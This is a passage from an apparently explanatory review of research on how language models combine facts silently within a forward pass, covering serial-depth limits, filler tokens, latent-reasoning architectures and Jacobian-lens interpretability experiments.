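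Karmim and colleagues trained models on ordinary sentences about 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, so that they could ask two-hop questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The training text included biographies of everyone, but it included statements combining facts for only one group. The researchers then trained the models on questions about three-quarters of that group and tested them on everyone else. With the best mixture of training text, the models correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. For people who had appeared only in biographies, they never got more than 2% right, although they could usually answer questions about the separate facts.

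Combined statements that named the friend left accuracy on the remaining quarter at 2%. Statements that omitted the name raised it to 54%, or 71% when written in a compact data format. When the text names the friend, the model can predict the birthday from the name, so it gets no practice in finding the friend internally. Text that spells out every step may therefore do little to prepare a model for answering without written steps.

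The 76% may overstate how well the models composed facts. The training text had already combined facts about those people, so the models could have stored some of the answers whole, and Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations tied to particular people. The near-zero score was for people who had appeared only in biographies. Their friends and enemies belonged to the same group, so every question about them combined two facts that the models had seen only on their own, as in the bottom row of Zhang's table. The experiment does not show how the models would have done if such a person had a friend from the other group.

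According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, models learn to combine facts sooner when the training data contains more combined facts for each single fact, and ordinary text often contains too few. Jiaran Ye and colleagues (2025) observed the same order of learning as Zhang's group. Models first memorised combinations, then handled new ones, and finally handled new first facts, but the second fact remained an obstacle. Yuekun Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of hops, though training on easier questions first reduces it considerably. Karmim's models had trained on no combinations longer than two hops and scored about 1% on three-hop questions. If every additional hop multiplies the data required, ordinary text is unlikely to teach models to compose long chains in general.

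### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a network finds bridges one after another, they should become readable in that order, followed by the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on questions with up to four hops. They inserted activations from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B into a separate prompt that led the same model to describe them. They then recorded the earliest layer at which each item appeared in the description.

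On two-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the bridge appeared before the answer, as expected. The bridge appeared on average at layer 4.6, at the position of the opening name, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the prompt. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers recall many related items at once, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. They compare the early answer to an intuition.

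A description can include items the model adds from its stored facts, and descriptions from early layers were noisy, although the answer still came first on four-hop questions after the researchers filtered the descriptions. An early answer may also be a guess, because the researchers did not remove questions with shortcuts. Llama 3's results give some reason to suspect guessing. Among questions whose separate facts it had stored, it answered 59% of those with two hops, 41% with three and 41% with four. If it had to find each bridge in turn, four hops should have been harder than three, unless the four-hop questions were easier in some other way. GPT-J's figures fell with each added hop, from 44% to 27% to 19%.

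They also disturbed the activations to see which ones mattered. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the end of the prompt did more damage than disturbing them at the opening name. In Llama 3, which answered far more of the questions correctly, the opening name mattered more. The early guess seems to have more influence in the weaker model. So the unexpected order is good evidence that models do not always work through a chain one link at a time, but they may still do so on questions where guessing fails.

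### Recent models

Greenblatt's tests at the start of 2026 show how much commercial models had improved. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions right and 34% of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 fell from 31% to 7%, and GPT-4 from about 10% to 4%. On four-hop questions, no model did much better than chance. These scores fall steeply with every hop, as one would expect if the models had to find each bridge, whereas Llama 3's scores on Liu's questions did not.

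The improvement on questions like the one about Tesla is notable because numbers had seemed to work poorly as bridges. In the earlier test set without shortcuts, the best models answered only about 5% of questions whose bridge was a year. The scores are not directly comparable, because ages are different from years and the two sets of questions differ in other ways. Greenblatt also could not inspect the training data, which may have contained some of the combined facts. This seems unlikely to explain most of the 60%, since people would rarely write about the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death.

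Smaller models can fail to combine facts even when they do not have to retrieve them from their weights. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu put all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and a question asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing. Smaller models did no better than guessing.

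Storing facts in early layers cannot be the cause here. The network has to find the linked person in the prompt and then search the prompt again using what it found, and it apparently had not learned to do the two searches in sequence. Other researchers have found that models can combine facts in a prompt, so this result may depend on the type of question and the training. Still, it suggests that commercial models have improved partly by learning the procedure itself, not just by storing facts in more suitable places.

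### General composition or stored combinations

These results could mean either that models have learned a general ability to combine any two facts they know, or that they have stored a very large number of combinations and only appear to be combining facts.

Stored combinations cannot explain how small models answered chains that were absent from their training data. They also cannot explain the results of replacing the vector for one bridge with the vector for another, or why Claude's answer changed when researchers swapped Texas for California, or "spider" for "ant". But the ability is not fully general, because Zhang's, Karmim's and Balesni's models failed to combine facts that they could recall perfectly. Stored answers and guesses also contribute to many scores, which is why scores fall when researchers remove these shortcuts.

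The evidence better fits a narrower ability, in which a model learns a procedure for joining facts and can apply it to new combinations, but only of facts stored in a form the procedure can use. For the second of two facts, this usually means that training must have required the later layers to look it up from an internal representation of its subject. Ordinary text trains this lookup for well-known facts whenever a writer refers to something indirectly and expects the reader to know what it is. For example, an article may mention "the country's capital" several sentences after naming the country. Such passages probably involve countries much more often than individual years, which would explain why models combined facts so much better when the link between them was a country.

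This explanation comes mainly from studies of small models, and nobody can yet check it against the training data of the largest ones. It predicts that, among facts a large model recalls equally well, the model should be better at using those that its training text often relied on without stating. Both simpler readings predict something different. A general ability to combine facts would apply equally to all of these facts, while a store of combinations would help only with pairs that the text had already joined.

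## How much reasoning fits before the first written word

A model has to combine two facts to answer the Tesla question immediately. Other problems need hundreds of steps, each using the result of the one before. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of such dependent steps, and the number of layers in a model limits the serial depth of a forward pass.

### Layers, positions and written tokens

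Take a model with 80 layers and put 1,000 filler tokens between the question and the answer. The network runs all 80 layers at each of these positions, which adds 80,000 layer computations. But a layer can use only what lower layers have computed, at its own position and at earlier ones. In the notation for the residual stream,

$$h_i^l \text{ depends on } h_j^{l-1} \text{ for } j \le i$$

Every step in a chain therefore moves up one layer, and no chain can pass through more than 80 layers. Extra positions let the network do more work in parallel but don't raise this limit.

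Suppose instead that the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Each written token is fed back in at the first layer, so a chain of computation can pass through all 80 layers, produce a token, and continue from that token through the same layers again.

| | Layer computations added | Longest chain, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | None | 80 |
| 1,000 filler tokens | 80,000 | 80 |
| 1,000 written tokens | 80,000 | 80,080 |

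Filler and written reasoning use the same number of layer computations here, but only written reasoning makes the chain of computation longer. Information can get back to the first layer only through the text, and each token carries little of it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one token can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector that produces it contains thousands of numbers.

### What the theorems prove

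To make this limit precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length $n$, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of $n$. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. Under fairly mild assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers without first writing out any reasoning can solve only problems in TC⁰.

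Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a tighter limit for networks that store each number in a fixed number of bits and round after every addition. Such networks can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates. No AC⁰ circuits can tell, for strings of every length, whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

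Written steps remove the limit. Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with $T$ written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can. In their proof, each written token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, the feed-forward network computes the result, and writing the result makes it available to the first layer on the next run. A very small number of steps does not help, because the network could instead try every possible text in parallel. For example, ten steps that each write a 0 or a 1 allow only 1,024 texts.

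The standard example of a problem that needs written steps is finding the final order of five objects in a row after $n$ instructions to rearrange them. A model that writes can record the order after each instruction. If the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for every $n$ without writing intermediate steps.

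When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than picking one of five objects at random. Transformers that wrote out the order after each instruction learned the task. The researchers also trained a network to predict all the intermediate orders without feeding its predictions back in, and it did poorly despite receiving the same information about how to solve the problem. The improvement must therefore have come largely from reading the results back, and not only from seeing the steps in training.

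These theorems are about problems that grow without limit, so they don't determine what a large model can do with a short one. Rearrangements can be grouped in any way without changing the result, so a network could combine the first instruction with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If each round took four layers, 80 layers would be enough for 20 rounds, or about a million instructions. A large model may have enough layers for any list a person would give it, though training won't necessarily lead it to this method.

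Another theorem sets a limit that does depend on the size of the network, but the limit is extremely loose. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), it guarantees that a network with $L$ layers fails on a certain task of depth $L$ when

$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the size of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits per number. Take a toy network with two layers, 8 heads, 64 numbers per vector and 16 bits per number. The left-hand side is 8,192, so the theorem applies only if $n$ is at least $8{,}192^{256}$, a number with about a thousand digits. Failures on inputs of ordinary length need some other explanation, such as what the network learned in training.

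The theory also explains how filler could help. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that fixed-depth transformers with a slightly idealised form of attention and enough filler can solve every problem in TC⁰. For example, to find out whether any three numbers in a list of ten add up to zero, a network with 1,000 filler positions could check a different choice of three numbers at each position, all at once. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the result hardly depends on the type of attention or the width of the network, but that fixed-precision numbers reduce the class to AC⁰. No amount of filler takes a fixed-depth network beyond TC⁰.

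### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a rough way to measure depth, because designs differ in how much they do in a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret, such as a written token. For a function $f$ that a network computes between two such steps,

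$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it from an input to an output. Each gate combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results, and adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$. Without the limit on size, a circuit could look up the answer to every possible input, as Block's machine does, and hard computations would count as shallow.

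Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but the depth of any circuit that works is an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtained bounds from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens:

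$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

With 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per vector and 131,072 tokens, the depth is $80 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 6{,}880$ operations. Doubling the size of the vectors adds only 320, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the whole computation can be nearly 7 million operations deep, but each opaque stretch is still limited to 6,880 because it ends with a written token.

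Deciding whether a token counts as an interruption takes some judgement. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as one if the model first learned its tokens from material that people can understand, and if developers have not since added new symbols or trained the model to use tokens as a code for its activations. Ordinary further training does not change the measure, even if it makes the written reasoning unreadable. Opaque serial depth therefore describes how much hidden sequential work a design allows, not how much of it a model does or whether anyone can follow the model's text.

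Depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues examined open models, and none of those that reason in writing had a depth above 17,000. Little information is available about closed models, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Meanwhile, models have become several times better at answering two-hop questions without first reasoning in writing. If the depth of other developers' models has changed as little, most of that improvement comes from better use of the layers.

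### The length of problem a model can solve at once

We can't tell from a bound on depth how hard a problem a model can solve silently. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured this for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), using 43 benchmarks in subjects including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and the use of software tools. They kept the models from writing any reasoning before an answer by using prompts and restricting the output format.

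Ward and colleagues described the difficulty of each question by the time $t$ that people typically need to answer it. They then fitted a curve of the form

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/t_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. At $t = t_{50}$ the model is right half of the time, and this value is its time horizon. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study of software tasks had let the models write out their reasoning, and found that their horizon doubled every 182 days. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4, because most of the later progress came from written reasoning.

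The human times are for people who could use a calculator, paper and pencil, but not a language model. Their quality varies. Some benchmarks came with measured times, the researchers ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times. The doubling time changed little when the researchers kept only questions with measured times.

A second measure of difficulty was the number of tokens that the reasoning model o3-mini needed to solve each question, taken from the shortest successful attempt out of eight. Questions that o3-mini failed on all eight attempts were excluded. On this scale, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days.

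If o3-mini had 80 layers (OpenAI has not published the number), its 1,500-token written solution could pass through 120,000 layers in sequence. A standard transformer that answers at once has only its own stack of layers, so it cannot repeat such a solution step by step. It has to take a shorter route, by working in parallel or by recalling something that o3-mini worked out in writing. Many of o3-mini's tokens may also have been unnecessary. GPT-5.5's answer is therefore not evidence that it silently goes through 1,500 tokens' worth of reasoning.

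Recall is also the main objection to the figure in minutes. A person may need three minutes to derive a formula that a model has memorised, and the model's answer would then count as three minutes of reasoning. Ward and colleagues accept that some of their questions test recall, but think the large number of reasoning questions makes the result a good, if imperfect, measure of reasoning. When they analysed each subject separately, the doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, so no single subject explains the growth. This does not settle the objection, because models have probably memorised more in every subject.

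Other features of the test could make the figure too low. Reasoning models rarely have to answer without reasoning, so the format may be unfamiliar to them, and better prompts might raise their scores. The time horizon is best read as a summary of performance on a particular mixture of questions. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 25 minutes by 2030, but the confidence interval is wide, so any such date is very uncertain.

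### Filler tokens

Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised written reasoning in 2022, had a model write filler, a row of dots as long as the solution would have been, and it did no better than when it answered directly. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and also found no benefit. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, so the transformer design does not rule it out. But the models learned this only after training on written solutions to the same task, with steps that could run in parallel.

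The recent commercial models that Greenblatt tested benefited from filler without any such training. On three-hop questions, filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Outside researchers cannot read these models' activations, so the results do not show what happens at the filler positions.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, investigated this in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used dots, numbers or letters as filler in tasks with known intermediate results:

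| Task | DeepSeek V3 without and with filler | Kimi K2 without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add the atomic numbers of two elements | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Give the last letter of a region's capital, and similar questions | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a chain of simple equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Numbers and letters in scrambled order helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, which is expected if the gain comes from work on the question, because tokens cannot attend to text that comes after them. Filler slightly improved the accuracy of another large model, Qwen 3 480B, on the letter questions but not on addition.

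Researchers examined the filler dots with the logit lens. When DeepSeek added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. In those cases the model had retrieved both numbers but failed to add them.

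On the chain-of-equations task, filler worked differently from written steps. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in order from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seemed to spread the ordinary forward pass over more positions without making it longer, which fits the limit on serial depth. However, this comparison was visual and covered only one task.

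To test whether the answer depended on the filler, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They ran the model on one question but replaced the stored keys and values at the filler positions with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore held information about the particular question and influenced the answer. But the model could still read the original question directly, and the low rate of complete swaps suggests that this also influenced the answer.

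A more precise version of the test used sums of two atomic numbers, with 50 dots as filler. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable with the lens produced 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler. Replacing the other 41 positions had little effect. So the gain on these tasks is not just a side effect of a longer prompt, though it may have been in Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test.

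They also tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing them in advance. They combined the lens readings over many layers and positions into a list of 50 tokens, from which a separate language model guessed the results. The correct values were among its top guesses in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and the model. Some of this success came from the guesser's own knowledge. When the task was to add two atomic numbers, it named both numbers in 82% of cases for DeepSeek and 90% for Kimi. After the researchers replaced those numbers in the list with random ones, it still named both in 39% and 28% of cases, probably because the list also contained the names of the elements.

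Every task in the study had intermediate results that could be expressed as a number or a short name. The lens could not have detected results that can't be expressed this way, so the experiment shows only that some of the silent computation over filler is readable.

### Feeding activations back

Researchers can remove the limit on serial depth by changing the design, so that activations return to the lower layers without becoming text. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with what they call continuous thought. In Coconut's latent mode, the next input is the final vector $h_t$ itself, not the embedding of a token:

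$$e_{t+1} = h_t$$

An 80-layer model runs through 80,000 layers in sequence over 1,000 latent steps, just as it would when writing 1,000 tokens. But each latent step returns the whole vector to the first layer instead of reducing it to a single token. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, the opaque depth rises from 6,880 to nearly 7 million.

Recurrent or looped models, such as Ouro, repeat some of their layers before they produce each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens. One block of its layers can run any number of times, and more repetitions improved its results, especially in mathematics and coding. Unlike training on written solutions, this method needs no special training examples.

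Looping lets a developer add depth without adding parameters. It does not always make a model unusually deep, since two passes through 60 layers have about the same depth as one pass through 120. But even a modest number of passes can matter. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer with filler can solve problems that probably lie outside TC⁰. These include the rearrangement of five objects, for which each loop could carry out one round of pairing.

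Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, combined latent steps with ordinary text. Their model writes a special token to enter latent mode, reasons in vectors for a while, and returns to text when it needs to run a program, search the web or answer. Because a final vector does not look like a normal input, a small added network adjusts it first:

$$e_{t+1} = h_t + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t)$$

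They trained Qwen3 models on solutions in which latent steps replaced some of the written ones. They then rewarded the models for correct answers, correct formatting and tool use, and let them learn how much reasoning to do in latent steps and how much in writing.

Among models with 8 billion parameters, the hybrid and an equivalent text model both scored 78% on a standard set of mathematics problems after the first stage of training, while Coconut scored 51%. After the second stage, the hybrid scored 85% and the best text model scored 83%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. The hybrid's advantage was larger on tasks that required searching the web, and the hybrid models generated up to 54% fewer steps in total. Latent mode seems to have shortened reasoning without making the models much better at mathematics.

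Zou and colleagues then changed the latent vectors while the models worked on the mathematics problems. These are the results for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters:

| Change to the latent steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Replace each vector with the embedding of the nearest token | 87% |
| No latent mode | 79% |
| Shuffle the vectors within each stretch | 76% |
| Stop each stretch after one step | 75% |
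| Use the vectors from a different problem | 49% |

The model clearly used the content of its latent steps, since vectors from another problem lowered its score much more than having none. The order and number of steps also mattered. Continuous thought can in principle carry far more than text, but replacing each vector with the nearest token's embedding lowered the score by only one point, so this model needed little beyond what a single token could carry. This is probably because its training pulled the latent vectors towards the embeddings of the words they had replaced.

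### Training a model to leave out the steps

Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) kept the ordinary design and trained models to do without written steps. They gradually removed the steps from the worked examples used in training, so the model had to compute more of them in its forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this adds no serial depth. It can work only if the layers have enough room for the missing steps or if a shorter method exists.

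A design called CODI adds depth as well. The same model learns to solve a problem both with written steps, as a teacher, and with a few latent vectors, as a student. Training pushes the student's activations just before the answer to match the teacher's. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether the student then goes through the teacher's steps. They trained a small CODI model with three layers and six latent steps on sequences of the form

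$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means that only the remainder after division by 50 counts. With inputs 7, 8 and 3, the intermediate result is $7 \times 8 + 1 = 57$, which becomes 7, and the answer is $7 \times 3 + 1 = 22$.

On problems of this length, the student did form the intermediate result, which the researchers could read with the logit lens at all six latent positions. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the latent positions and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 4%. They also gave the model a wrong second input and patched in activations from a run with the right one. Patching at the first two latent positions usually restored the correct answer, but patching at later ones never did, so the model did most of the computation early and mainly carried the result forward afterwards. The last input went straight to the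 answer position without passing through the latent steps. Results were similar on problems with one more step, where both intermediate results were readable.

With four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two. They explain that the model can often get the answer from the last few inputs alone, because some steps erase information about earlier ones. Under mod 50, for example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so the two can no longer be told apart. If an input is 0, the next result is 1 whatever came before. When they replaced 50 with a prime number, only an input of 0 erased information. Accuracy then fell, and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to read.

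The training is a likely reason the chain disappeared at four or five steps. It compared the student with the teacher only just before the answer, so the latent steps did not have to hold the teacher's intermediate results. A shortage of serial depth cannot be the reason, because six latent steps gave the model at least one full pass through its layers for each calculation.

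## Whether the silent steps are themselves word-like

Researchers could read many of the silent steps in these experiments as words or numbers. For example, DeepSeek's activations over the filler dots pointed to the atomic numbers it had to add. This may mean that the steps consist of something like words, or only that the researchers' tools turn any activation into a list of words.

"Word-like" can mean several things. In the strongest sense, a step would be an inner sentence whose parts have definite roles, so that "the dog bit the man" differs from "the man bit the dog". In a weaker sense, a step would be a single concept tied to an item in the model's vocabulary, such as "spider", with no grammar connecting it to other concepts. In the weakest sense, a step would only have to be something the model could report if asked. A step could meet this standard without containing words, just as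 a person can report picturing a red chair even though her mental image contains none.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The most direct evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built it by calculating how small changes to an activation affect the model's output.

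Suppose someone adds a very small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $i$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions. If $L$ is the last layer and $j$ is any position from $i$ onwards, the alteration is roughly

$$\Delta h_j^L \approx \frac{\partial h_j^L}{\partial h_i^l}\,\delta$$

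The fraction stands for the Jacobian, a table that gives the effect of each number in $h_i^l$ on each number in $h_j^L$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, which gave one matrix for each layer:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{i,\;j \ge i,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^L}{\partial h_i^l}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiplied it by this matrix and then treated the result as if it had come from the last layer:

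$$\text{JLens}(h^l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h^l)\big)$$

If $J_l$ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging matters because the effect of an activation depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks about legs, a slight push towards "spider" makes "8" more likely. Suppose the push raises the score of "8" by 3 in ten of the 1,000 prompts, raises the score of "spider" by 1 in 300 of them, and has no other effect. The average effect is 0.03 for "8" and 0.3 for "spider", so the lens links this direction to "spider". Averaging preserves the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word and removes most of the effects specific to one prompt.

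Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he explains that the J-lens is less prone than the tuned lens to jump ahead to the final answer because a Jacobian describes the effect of an extremely small change, too small to trigger the computations that produce that answer. Nanda adds that the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes mostly from counting effects on later words as well as on the next one.

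### The J-space

The J-lens gives every token $w$ in the vocabulary its own vector $v_w$ at each layer, namely the row for that token in the matrix $W_U J_l$. The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream contains numbers, so a sum of enough of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. A description in words would then say nothing special about the activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only a few vectors at a time, and only in positive amounts:

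$$h^l \approx \sum_w c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \qquad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_w \text{ above zero}$$

The J-space is the set of activations that such a sum can produce exactly. The researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because about 25 vectors were distinguishable from chance in a typical activation. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the activation minus that point.

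The lens gave meaningful readings from about a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly showed the next word. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model studied most, so most of what the network represents is not word-like even in the weaker sense. But a silent step could still depend on the small part that is word-like.

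### Swapping the bridge

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word-linked vector for another. Let $V$ be a matrix with two columns, the vectors for "spider" and "ant". They first calculated how much of each the activation contained, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

If the activation contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" before the swap, it contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" afterward. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. Making this swap at every token position changed the model's answer about the web-spinning animal from 8 legs to 6.

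They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the bridge with a random item of the same kind. The answer that fitted the new bridge became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

These swaps show that word-linked vectors can redirect an answer, but other representations of the bridge might do so equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation without using the J-lens. For a bridge such as China, they averaged the activations from many prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the bridges. They split the result into a J-space part, which typically made up 10–15% of its variation, and a remainder. On 90 two-hop prompts, they swapped each part separately:

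| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new bridge |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two bridge words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the second representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word-linked part held at its original values | 6% |

The smaller, word-linked (J-space) part had a much larger effect than the remainder. The last row suggests that the remainder worked mainly because later layers turned it back into word-linked form. But holding the word-linked part at its original values also kept the original bridge in place as a competing signal, so the 6% does not show what the remainder could do if the word-linked part were absent. The 61% is stronger evidence, because in that test the word-linked part changed the answer even though the much larger remainder still represented the original bridge.

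### Several steps, and a rhyme

The prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" requires two intermediate results, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. Opus 4.5 answered correctly at once. All three numbers rose in the lens's ranking through the middle layers. The number 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that each number affected the computation at about the depth where the lens showed it.

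Nanda finds this result particularly convincing. The researchers found the same bands of layers when they represented the numbers by differences between average activations, so the order does not come from the lens. The boundaries may be less sharp than they look because the researchers sampled only some of the layers. Liu and colleagues found a different order in smaller models, where the answer to a four-hop question could become readable before its first bridge. The steps may stay in order in arithmetic because a guess is less useful there.

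A model can also prepare a word several words before writing it. Given the opening line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it. This is probably the most literally word-like of the silent steps, because rhyme depends on the word itself, and "combat" would not fit the line even though it means much the same as "fight".

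In another experiment, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they replaced the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model wrote the Chinese word for "long". The English vectors seem to represent meanings that the model can express in Chinese. Nanda warns that English tokens may rank highly for less interesting reasons. For instance, their vectors may be longer, and words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar vectors.

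The intermediate step can also be a decision. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last result had made it either happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat the last choice or switch, and answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both versions mentioned both strategies. Swapping the vectors for these words between the two versions reversed both answers. Nanda has no good alternative explanation for this result, since neither word was about to be the model's next token.

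### One concept in many uses

If "France" is a single concept that different computations can use, changing it should change every answer that depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", making the same swap from France to China each time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that Claude then answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan" for the capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic argues that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

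The full test was less successful than this example. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. Each kind of question had 12 pairs of items to swap, for a total of $16 \times 12 = 192$ trials. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Swaps usually failed when the vector for the original word was weak before the swap.

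The researchers offer two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent those numbers with vectors that do not align with the number words. The France example is good evidence that the model uses a shared representation of the country to answer at least some questions. A 40% success rate is too low to conclude that models generally use concepts this way, but it is much higher than one would expect if each question had its own unrelated copy of the concept.

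### A simpler explanation and a replication

A successful swap does not always mean that the model found a bridge and then looked up a second fact. Nanda gives the example "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The vector for Paris may be roughly the vector for France plus a direction that means "capital city":

$$v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{France}} + d_{\text{capital}}$$

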